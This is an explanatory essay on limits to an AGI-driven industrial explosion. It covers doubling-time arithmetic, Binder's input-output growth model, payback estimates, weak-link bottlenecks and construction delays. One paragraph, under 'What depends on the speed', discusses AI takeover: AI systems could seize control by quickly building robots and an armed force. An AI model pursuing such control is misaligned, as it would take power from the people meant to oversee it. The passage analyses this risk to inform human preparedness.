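# Materials, energy, chips and permits as limits on industrial growth after AGI

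## Why doubling times matter and what can stretch them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. It could probably run physical machinery too, since guiding a robot arm or an excavator from a distance is a kind of remote work. AGI-run factories could make robots, and the robots could build more factories. Once machines can build more machines without human labour, physical production could grow very fast, in what is called an industrial explosion. Its speed would depend on things that intelligence alone does not supply, including metal, chips, electricity, land and permission to build.

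No AGI exists yet. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports failed attempts to automate Binder's own job at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. But AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Better software can be used to make the next improvement almost at once, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware typically has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A world with AGI could therefore have plenty of engineering skill and still be short of electrical transformers.

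### Workers as a manufactured good

Capital goods, such as machine tools, power plants and factories, are used to make other things. At present the supply of workers limits how many of them are worth having. For example, a workshop with one machinist gains little from a fifth lathe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives this as the reason the stock of machines has never grown explosively, even though machines have taken over much factory work. Binder adds that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

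A robot that can do a worker's job is a capital good, so industry can manufacture its own workforce. Binder compares a humanoid robot to a car, which uses similar metal, motors, batteries and electronics, and expects the robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. A $30,000 robot that runs day and night and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That calculation covers a single robot built by an existing supply chain. Doubling the whole economy would take longer, roughly a year by Binder's estimate, because the robots must also reproduce the steelworks, chip plants and power stations behind them.

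Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replies that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. Binder grants that the second forecast may be right, but calls it a claim about technology, not economics. That seems fair as far as it goes, and it means that anyone who accepts full automation but still expects slow growth has to identify what would limit physical supply.

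### The arithmetic of doubling

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* multiplies by e^(gt) over *t* years, and it has doubled when that factor equals 2. Hence

T = 0.693 / g

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.0 percent for 2026, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 23 years. (The IMF's figure is an annual increase, not a continuous rate, but at 3 percent the two hardly differ. At high speed they do: an economy that doubles in a year has a continuous rate of 0.693 and an annual increase of 100 percent.)

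| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate, per year | Growth over ten years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.693 | about 1,000-fold | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 4-fold | 17 years |
| 23 years | 0.030 | 1.35-fold | 77 years |

Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Reaching that level would take a few years if output doubled every year, but a lifetime at today's pace.

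Industrial growth here means growth in physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines. Gross domestic product is a poor guide to it, because prices would collapse for whatever the machines made in bulk. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of farming, which shrank to less than one percent of US GDP because it became so much more productive.

A longer doubling time eventually reduces output more than a late start does. If two otherwise identical economies double every year but one starts two years late, the latecomer will always have a quarter of the other's output. If they start together but shortages stretch one economy's doubling time to two years, it will have one thirty-second of the other's output after ten years, and the gap will still be widening. An obstacle that recurs with every doubling therefore deserves more attention than one that industry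 has to overcome only once.

Yearly doubling could not go on for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use kept pace with output, it would reach about 10 percent of that sunlight after ten doublings and 100 percent after little more than three more. The dispute over limits is about the first ten or so doublings.

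### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour. Workers might carry cameras and microphones so that an AI can follow what they do, advise them in real time and reorganise the plant around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs, or roughly tenfold in all. Human performance has a limit, so the gain comes only once. The estimate also looks generous, because it counts only improvements in labour, and making ten times as many goods would still take far more metal and electricity.

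Autonomous robot factories come next. A large set of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself by making every part it contains, including the machines that make the parts. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling to take between one year and a few years once AI can run the machines.

In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build a wide range of structures. Small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions and rat populations in about six weeks, and from such cases Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on speed. The flies show that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but they eat ready-made food, whereas a robot factory has to start from ore. The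 comparison is therefore weak evidence about any industry that still mines and refines.

Autonomous robot factories are the main subject from here on, because they are the stage at which growth can compound but still relies on, and can be limited by, recognisable mines, power plants and chip factories. Growth may speed up during this stage, since manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Based on other industries' track records, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. But they caution that a necessary kind of equipment could hold back all the rest if it gets cheaper more slowly than robots do and nothing can replace it.

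### What depends on the speed

The doubling time matters partly because it affects the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. If industry grows fast, such systems could quickly build new robots and a new armed force. Otherwise, they would have to rely on weapons and factories that people had already automated, or on people themselves. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster buildout makes takeover possible sooner. A slower buildout gives people years to notice the new mines and power lines, argue about them and respond. It also keeps AI dependent on human suppliers for longer, though Cotra and Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about whether that dependence will end soon or may never end.

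However, slow industry does not slow every danger, and physical delay favours the attacker when the defence needs factories but the attack does not. Chan and colleagues give the example of an engineered virus, which spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it person by person.

The other reason is military power. An automated economy could make shells and drones without defence workers, and Binder observes that with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. Whether such a lead would last depends on the type of growth, according to Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). Under exponential growth, two countries with the same doubling time keep the same relative size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader pulls away, but only if it (or its trading bloc) already has more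 than half of world output, since the others could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that laggards can copy the leader's technology.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, includes the claim that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years, but partly by inventing better machines. In a buildout that mostly repeats existing designs, a doubling brings twice as many of the same weapons, which is a large advantage but not the same as a 30-year lead in technology.

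Slow permitting could also have strategic consequences, because countries differ in what they permit. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states could grow faster by reinvesting more of their output and ignoring environmental rules, and that this would shift power away from democracies.

### Shortages, delays and refusals

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. Such limits can make an input more expensive through shortages, delay it, or make it unavailable if it is refused.

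An economy can usually get around a shortage by spending more, and how much this slows growth depends on how much of the scarce input it uses. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's account. If the cost of everything mines supply tripled, mining would take up about 3 percent of the economy's effort, and growth would slow slightly. Tripling the cost of electricity or construction would slow growth much more.

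The faster an economy grows, the more output it loses to delay. If a factory takes two years to build, the rest of the economy grows by about 6 percent in that time at 3 percent annual growth, but quadruples in an economy that doubles every year. In the second case, the materials tied up in the unfinished factory could instead have gone into machines that copied themselves twice. Spending more can shorten some delays, but the price rises as they get shorter. New factories now take one to two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect very large cost penalties, and probably a need for new technology, if builders had to finish them in weeks.

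Refusals are decisions by people or governments, such as a planning authority turning down a power line, a state banning an export, or a company declining to sell. They can come suddenly and may not last. In 2026, for example, the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. Binder doubts that refusals could stop an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would be vastly richer within a few years.

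That argument works best for permission to build, where one willing country is enough, and less well for inputs that come from a single place. Davidson acknowledges that no country makes every essential product, and asks the reader to imagine the United States having to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest chip features. Davidson answers that a country might accept a steep temporary fall in output, threefold in the example given, and rebuild what it had lost. If so, a refusal to supply an input would delay growth rather than stop it, and the outcome would depend on how many years the rebuilding takes. Shortages can also become delays when high prices lead companies to open new mines, which takes years.

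### The assumption of capable robots

All of this assumes that robots can do the manual work. Binder sorted the tasks that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need and found that more than half would either disappear or suit a remote worker, while about a third require movement and manual dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robot hands modelled on human ones remain clumsy outside the specific task being demonstrated. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he does not expect dexterous hands to be generally available before 2030, but has some hope that they will be by 2040.

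If Brooks is right, growth would most likely start later. It could also start before automation is complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and Binder calculates that production could then grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, and demand for copper, chips and electricity would also have grown enormously by then.

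## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Once industry can manufacture its own workers, its maximum growth rate depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it, is the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests everything. Calculating it for a real country requires data on what every industry uses, which governments collect in input-output tables that list what each industry buys from every other industry.

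The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies it to the 2017 US tables, the most recent detailed set, to estimate how fast the same industries could grow if machines did all the work and nothing else about production changed.

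### A two-plant economy

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a dollar's worth of machine plant makes a dollar's worth of goods a year, and that it needs 50 cents' worth of power plant to run. The goods can become either kind of plant. Each extra dollar of yearly output then requires $1.50 of new equipment, so an economy that reinvests everything grows at

g = 1 / 1.50 = 0.67 per year

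and doubles in 0.693 × 1.50 = 1.04 years.

Now suppose power plant costs twice as much. An extra dollar of yearly output requires $2.00 of equipment, growth falls to 0.50 a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.39 years. The price of power plant has doubled, but the doubling time has risen by only a third, because power plant made up only a third of the equipment. In general, if an input accounts for a share *s* of all capital and becomes *m* times as expensive,

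new doubling time = old doubling time × [1 + s(m − 1)]

An input that makes up 1 percent of costs would have to become about a hundred times more expensive to double the economy's doubling time. This cost-share rule is the quickest way to judge whether an expensive input matters much, but it assumes that the economy can get more of the input by paying more.

Real factories also use up materials, and their equipment wears out. If each dollar of goods took 20 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, only 70 cents would remain to invest. Growth in the original example would fall to 0.70 / 1.50 = 0.47 a year, and the economy would double in about a year and a half.

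### From two plants to 398 industries

Binder does the same sum for 398 industries at once. Three matrices, which are simply large tables of numbers, describe how each industry produces:

- **A** (inputs) gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a car.
- **B** (capital) gives the dollars of each type of equipment or building that the industry must own per dollar of yearly output.
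- **D** (wear) gives the dollars of each type that the industry must replace every year, again per dollar of output.

Let *x* be the list of what all the industries produce in a year, and *ẋ* the speed at which those outputs are rising. Everything the economy makes has to go somewhere, which gives the balance equation

x = Ax + Dx + Bẋ + c

The terms on the right are materials, replacements, new capacity and household consumption. The model has no foreign trade. To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*, so that *ẋ = gx*. The equation becomes

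(I − A − D)x = gBx

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what remains of output after materials and wear. The right side is the equipment needed for growth. With one industry, this is the sum from the example above, 0.70 = *g* × 1.50.

With 398 industries, the unknowns are the growth rate, *g*, and the mix of industries that can sustain it, *x*. This is an eigenvalue problem, and *g* is the eigenvalue. Many combinations of *g* and *x* may solve the equation, but the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one has positive output in every industry. The *g* in that solution is the Von Neumann growth rate.

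The calculated mix of industries differs greatly from that of the present American economy. Machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from about 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. The growth rate therefore applies to an economy that has already shifted to this mix, which would take several years.

Binder takes the capital figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities that private industry relies on, for a total of about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent, so industries that own mostly machines must spend more of their output on replacement.

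### Machines in place of workers

These matrices contain no labour, so solving the equation as it stands assumes that labour costs nothing. Binder then adds two industries, robots and computing. Every other industry has to buy from these two in proportion to the wages it now pays. Manual work requires a robot body and computing to control it, while office work requires only computing.

The model's robot costs $30,000. Because it works almost continuously, it replaces about four full-time workers who earn $70,000 each, so replacing a dollar of yearly manual wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. For computing, Binder relies on Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times that many and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. Since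 people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server can replace about 130 workers, at a capital cost of about 5 cents per dollar of yearly wages.

These costs slow growth only a little. With plants running nearly around the clock, the rate is 0.85 a year if labour is free and 0.79 if industry has to build the robots and servers. Binder also tests a case where robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. The cost-share rule gives nearly the same result. At the normal price, robots and computing make the doubling time about 8 percent longer than it would be with free labour, so at ten times the price they should make it about 80 percent longer.

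Binder later calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase insignificant. That is too strong, because the increase adds more than seven months to each doubling, although growth would still be very fast. A tenfold increase may also be too mild a test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. But the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, and the model doesn't include any further fall.

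### Results at each level of plant use

Most factories stand idle for much of the week, so the same equipment could produce more. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers to compare four levels of use. At "full production", every machine runs during the hours a plant is already staffed. Emergency utilisation is the output plants could sustain in a national emergency by running nearly around the clock, with stops for maintenance. The last level, 168 hours a week, allows no stops.

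| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

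Each row of the table keeps the adjustments from the rows above it. Before subtracting consumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a robot economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every 14 to 9 months. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than human crews do, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The upper figure is a theoretical limit, so the actual growth rate would probably be nearer the lower one. The table assumes that machines wear out with age, however heavily they are used. If wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week.

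The third row doubles the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. Binder's tests of larger increases illustrate the cost-share rule. When copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times as much capital, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.788 to 0.770. When oil and gas need ten times as much, growth falls to 0.410, because far more of the economy's capital is in oil and gas. Binder intends the doubling to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels as well as poorer ores. It looks too small for that, because growth is only 0.45 to 0.50, even before lags are included, in separate runs where solar power with batteries or nuclear power supplies the whole grid.

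The fourth row assumes that equipment takes an average of one month to start producing, and structures an average of six months. These delays reduce growth more than the robots and computing do.

Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder uses a standard model, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs goods now against more goods later:

chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) / θ

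Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2, so if ρ is small, a society would reinvest between half and all of its net output. Binder's illustrative values give a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency utilisation.

No planner would really make this choice. Rivalry between countries could push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years. Fear of catastrophe could push reinvestment down, because people who doubt they will see the future have less reason to save for it. People could still get richer while saving less. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and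 so would the flow of goods to consumers.

### Other countries and other methods

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether the American figures reflect some peculiarity of US industry or bookkeeping. The data are coarser, covering 45 industries. Germany is the slowest, with a doubling time of 1.8 years. The average is 1.3 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known distortions. The US figure is also 1.3 years, compared with 1.1 in the detailed tables, so the coarse data probably understate growth a little everywhere. The similarity between countries makes it unlikely that a quirk of US accounts explains the result. But the comparison leaves out China, the largest manufacturer, and an error in the method would affect every country alike.

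All these figures are based on the production methods of the late 2010s, which companies chose when labour was expensive and capital cheap. Binder then changed the methods, using only technology that exists or once existed. The most certain change is to remove what factories have only because people work there, including offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, assuming emergency utilisation, lags as short as those of the fastest demonstrated projects, and no time spent on permits.

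Three further changes are less certain. AI could run average plants more like the best ones, use more robots and less specialised machinery, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durability matters less in an economy that doubles yearly, because a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the total stock. All the changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling about every six months. However, the upper figure depends on estimates of how much cheaper engineers could make each type of equipment, which Binder took from the AI model Claude without measurements to support them.

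Returning to older production methods can also speed up growth. The Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines. That was profitable when wages were rising, but it increased the capital needed for each ton of steel. With robot labour at about 8 percent of today's wages, a mill that uses more labour and less machinery could be the better choice again. For goods that have stayed comparable, such as aluminium, Binder let the model pick the cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017. If the comparison includes only goods measured in units like tons or kilowatt-hours, and factories also drop their offices and cabs, growth reaches 1.12 a year. With more goods and the less certain changes, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

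Binder's central estimate from this work is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end is much better supported, because it requires little more than removing human workplaces and using some old methods for making basic materials. Binder did not recalculate the effect of depletion for the new methods, and consumption would lengthen these doubling times as it does the others.

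### Payback times and learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought reach a similar answer with a much simpler method. They estimate how long capital takes to earn back its cost. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its physical capital, which suggests a payback time of about two years. They expect the longer hours robots could work, including nights, to outweigh the cost of the robots. They then add a two- to fourfold gain from better management by AI, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

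Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years. An economy that doubles in one year has to recover it about ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the robot's price.

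The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Binder suggested the manufacturing calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and it is close to a one-industry version of their input-output model. The manufacturing calculation leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories, so the input-output figure deserves more weight. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. This shows that factories can expand that fast, but these industries drew on a much larger economy that was hardly growing.

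Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because of learning curves, in which costs fall by a roughly constant fraction each time production doubles. If robots and other machines became half as expensive, the same output would buy twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Studies of past industries differ widely on how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The estimates range from one to ten in chemicals and from two to ten in energy, and the figure for the economy as a whole is about three. Computer chips, a famous exception, took only a fifth of a doubling.

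At the rate for the whole economy, an industry that starts out doubling every year would take three years for its first three doublings, 18 months for the next three and nine months for the three after that. Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend to a billionfold increase in robots and get doubling times of less than a day. That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates far beyond the data.

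In Binder's model, robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fast-growing economy, and even if robots and computing were free, growth would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. For growth to double, machine tools, metals, buildings and power plants would also have to become much cheaper. These old industries have already produced so much that they would take longer than robot makers to double their cumulative output.

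### The weak-links objection

Many economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a 2024 forecast by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who get 0.7 points by changing some of Acemoglu's assumptions. Neither figure conflicts with Binder's, because neither is a forecast for an economy in which machines do all the work. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for ten years.

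Jones and Tonetti themselves present a more serious challenge, because they do consider full automation. They argue that production consists of many tasks and that the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit the total. In their model, output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y₁, Y₂, …* of each task as follows:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, nothing fully makes up for a missing task. For example, if σ is 0.5 and two tasks are each performed in the amount 1, total output is 0.5. If a machine then performs the first task in unlimited amounts, output rises only to 1, because the amount of the second task is still 1.

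Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and calculate that unlimited productivity in all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

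The same model produces explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task, so the disagreement is largely about when that happens. If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti find growth of only 2.5 percent in 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. These dates depend on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner.

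A few tasks may still resist automation in an economy that already has AGI and capable robots, and estimates differ on how much they would limit growth. Binder's figure of 20-fold growth with one task in 20 left to people assumes that workers freed from the other tasks move into that one. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 3.6-fold when machines perform 95 percent of tasks perfectly, but it holds the output of the other 5 percent fixed. Binder is surely right that freed workers would raise that output.

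The 20-fold figure may be too high, depending on which tasks one counts. Binder means one in 20 of the tasks people do now, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already perform about four-fifths of all tasks. If 5 percent of all tasks could never be automated, those tasks would make up about a quarter of what people do today, and moving everyone into them would increase the labour available for them only about fourfold.

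A weak link, meaning a task that is hard to automate, slows the industrial explosion only if factories, mines or power plants depend on it. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten, caring for a dementia patient at night, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Industry can make machines without most of these. The output of steel and electricity could therefore double every year or two while GDP grew slowly, because scarce human services would take up a growing share of total spending.

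Industries in Binder's model use inputs in fixed proportions, so a steel mill without electricity makes no steel, however much ore it has. This makes weak links more limiting than under Jones and Tonetti's assumption, which allows some substitution. Growth in the model is still fast because the automated economy can make more of everything it needs, including workers. That conclusion fails if the economy cannot make some essential input, or can make it only slowly.

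### What averages can hide

Input-output tables might not reveal such an input, because they record dollars spent and group many different products into each industry. Although the tables cover 398 industries, capital figures exist for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives each industry the average of its group. A product whose plants are unusually large or slow to expand can therefore look as easy to scale up as other products in its group.

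ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, are a small part of machinery spending in the tables. The model has no foreign trade, so it treats these machines, which are imported from the Netherlands, as if domestic industry could make more of them in the usual way. The 2017 prices reflect what customers paid for a modest number of machines that year, and are a poor guide to what it would take to make ten times as many.

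Ordinary errors in costs are unlikely to overturn Binder's result. The estimated growth rate of 0.59 a year would have to be about 20 times too high for the true rate to be 3 percent, that of today's world economy. Under the cost-share rule, if an item that makes up a thousandth of all capital became a hundred times more expensive, the doubling time would increase by only about 10 percent.

The rule no longer applies when money cannot buy more of the item. Suppose manufacturers could double the stock of one essential machine only every three years, whatever they spent, and nothing could replace it. Once they had used up any spare capacity, the output of everything that depended on the machine would also double only every three years, however small the machine's share of total cost. Binder doubts that chip production would hold growth back in this way, because chips are a small part of the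 capital an automated economy needs and the economy could offset long lead times by expanding chip production. But Binder concedes that a chip bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector of the model.

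## How waiting times slow growth

An input-output table shows how much steel and machinery a power plant contains, but not how long the plant takes to build. The faster the economy would otherwise grow, the more this delay slows it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy grows at 0.79 a year if all new equipment starts producing immediately, but at only 0.49 if structures take two years to start producing.

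Today's prices already include a little of the cost of waiting. Investors who commit money for two years expect interest on it, which at 5 percent a year adds about 10 percent to the effective cost of a project. The same wait would add far more in an economy that doubles every year.

### Growth with a delay

Suppose that an economy's capital, *K*, yields enough each year to replace what wears out and to add new capital worth *aK*. If new capital works at once, the growth rate is *a*. Now let everything the economy builds take *L* years to start working. The capital that starts up today then comes from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller:

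yearly increase in K(t) = a × K(t − L)

In steady growth at a rate *g*, the yearly increase is *gK(t)*, and the capital of *L* years ago was *e^(−gL)* times today's. Dividing both sides by *K(t)* gives

g = a·e^(−gL)

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With *a* = 1 and a two-year delay, a guess of 0.5 makes the right side 0.37, which is lower than the guess, and a guess of 0.4 makes it 0.45, which is higher. The two sides are equal when *g* is about 0.43.

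Because of the term *e^(−gL)*, a delay slows growth proportionally more in a faster-growing economy. The economy of a few years ago had to fund today's new capacity, and when growth is fast, that economy was much smaller than today's. A six-month delay removes less than 2 percent of the growth rate in an economy that would otherwise grow at 3 percent a year. It removes 30 percent if *a* is 1, and 43 percent if *a* is 2.

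Binder derives the same equation and points out that once the delay is at least as long as the doubling time, more productive equipment adds little to growth. If *a* is 1 and the delay is ten years, the growth rate is 0.17. Doubling the productivity of all equipment would raise it to 0.22, while halving the delay would raise it to 0.27.

### When only some equipment is slow

Most equipment does not take ten years to arrive, though some mines do. Suppose that a share *s* of all capital takes *L* years and the rest works at once. To keep the two in proportion, the economy has to start today on the slow equipment it will need in *L* years, when it will be *e^(gL)* times larger. It therefore spends *e^(gL)* times as much on slow equipment as it would if there were no delay, and the equation becomes

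g[(1 − s) + s·e^(gL)] = a

The table gives doubling times for *a* = 1.

| Delay | If all capital waits | If 4 percent of capital waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 10 months |
| 10 years | 4 years | 22 months |

The part in square brackets is the cost-share rule again, with *e^(gL)* as the price increase, so a delay has the same effect on growth as a higher price. With a two-year delay for 4 percent of capital, the price increase is about fivefold and the economy hardly notices. With a ten-year delay it is about 43-fold, and the slow equipment takes up nearly two-thirds of all investment, although it makes up only 4 percent of the capital in use. (If growth had stayed at 1 a year, the increase would have been 22,000-fold. Slower growth makes waiting cheaper, which is why the economy still doubles every 22 months.)

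Binder's treatment of timber shows how much a small industry with a long delay can slow growth. The model assumes that wood comes from existing forests and takes 90 days to harvest and mill. When Binder replaced this with a one-year growing cycle, growth fell by 0.15 to 0.45 a year in the economies that combine old and new production methods. Most trees take far longer than a year to grow. In reality, builders short of timber would use steel or concrete, but the model doesn't allow this substitution within a given production method.

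### What the equations leave out

Builders buy materials throughout construction, but the equations assume that they spend everything on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore takes the effective delay to be about half the construction time, so its six-month average for structures would fit buildings that take about a year. If spending is spread evenly over ten years, the 22-month doubling time falls to 17 months, and the four-year doubling time to just under three years.

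Large projects can also open in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that very large data centres consist of several buildings, so crews can work on them in parallel. The first building can bring in revenue while the last is still being built.

Another assumption is that every industry needs slow equipment in a fixed proportion and that nothing can replace it. Using less of it helps surprisingly little. If industry halved its need, from 4 percent of capital to 2 percent, a ten-year delay would still mean a doubling time of about 20 months. With a substitute that cost ten times as much but was available at once, the economy would double in about 11 months. An AI-run economy might therefore choose equipment that arrives sooner, even at prices that would seem absurd today.

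A stockpile or spare capacity helps only for a while. An economy that starts with four times as much slow-to-build equipment as it needs can double twice before it runs short. At one doubling a year, that takes two years, which covers a two-year delay but not a ten-year one.

The equations are also too optimistic because they assume the economy has been growing steadily for a long time. In such an economy, planners ordered the equipment that takes ten years to arrive ten years ago, in quantities suited to an economy 43 times as large as it was then. Nobody will have placed those orders before an industrial explosion starts. Until the first deliveries arrive, the economy has to manage with the equipment it already has or find a substitute. Even short delays slow growth substantially at this stage. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average lag of about four to six months extends the first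 doubling of electricity production from 2.4 years to about four.

### What makes up a lead time

A lead time is the wait from decision or order to working equipment. It can include a queue at the supplier, paperwork such as permits, construction, and physical processes such as concrete hardening. The construction lag is the part of that wait during which materials sit in something that does not yet produce anything. It usually covers only construction and physical processes, and is the delay to use for *L* in the equations.

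Lead times can be much longer than assembly times. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines. Assembly takes only four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the chip factory.

Binder leaves out queues, counting a power transformer as three months of manufacturing although buyers wait years for one. This is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where suppliers expand along with their customers and a waiting customer can use its steel for something else. It is less reasonable for the early years, because a long queue is a sign that the supplier has too little capacity. Shortening the queue requires another factory, which itself takes time to build and needs parts from suppliers who may also be short of capacity.

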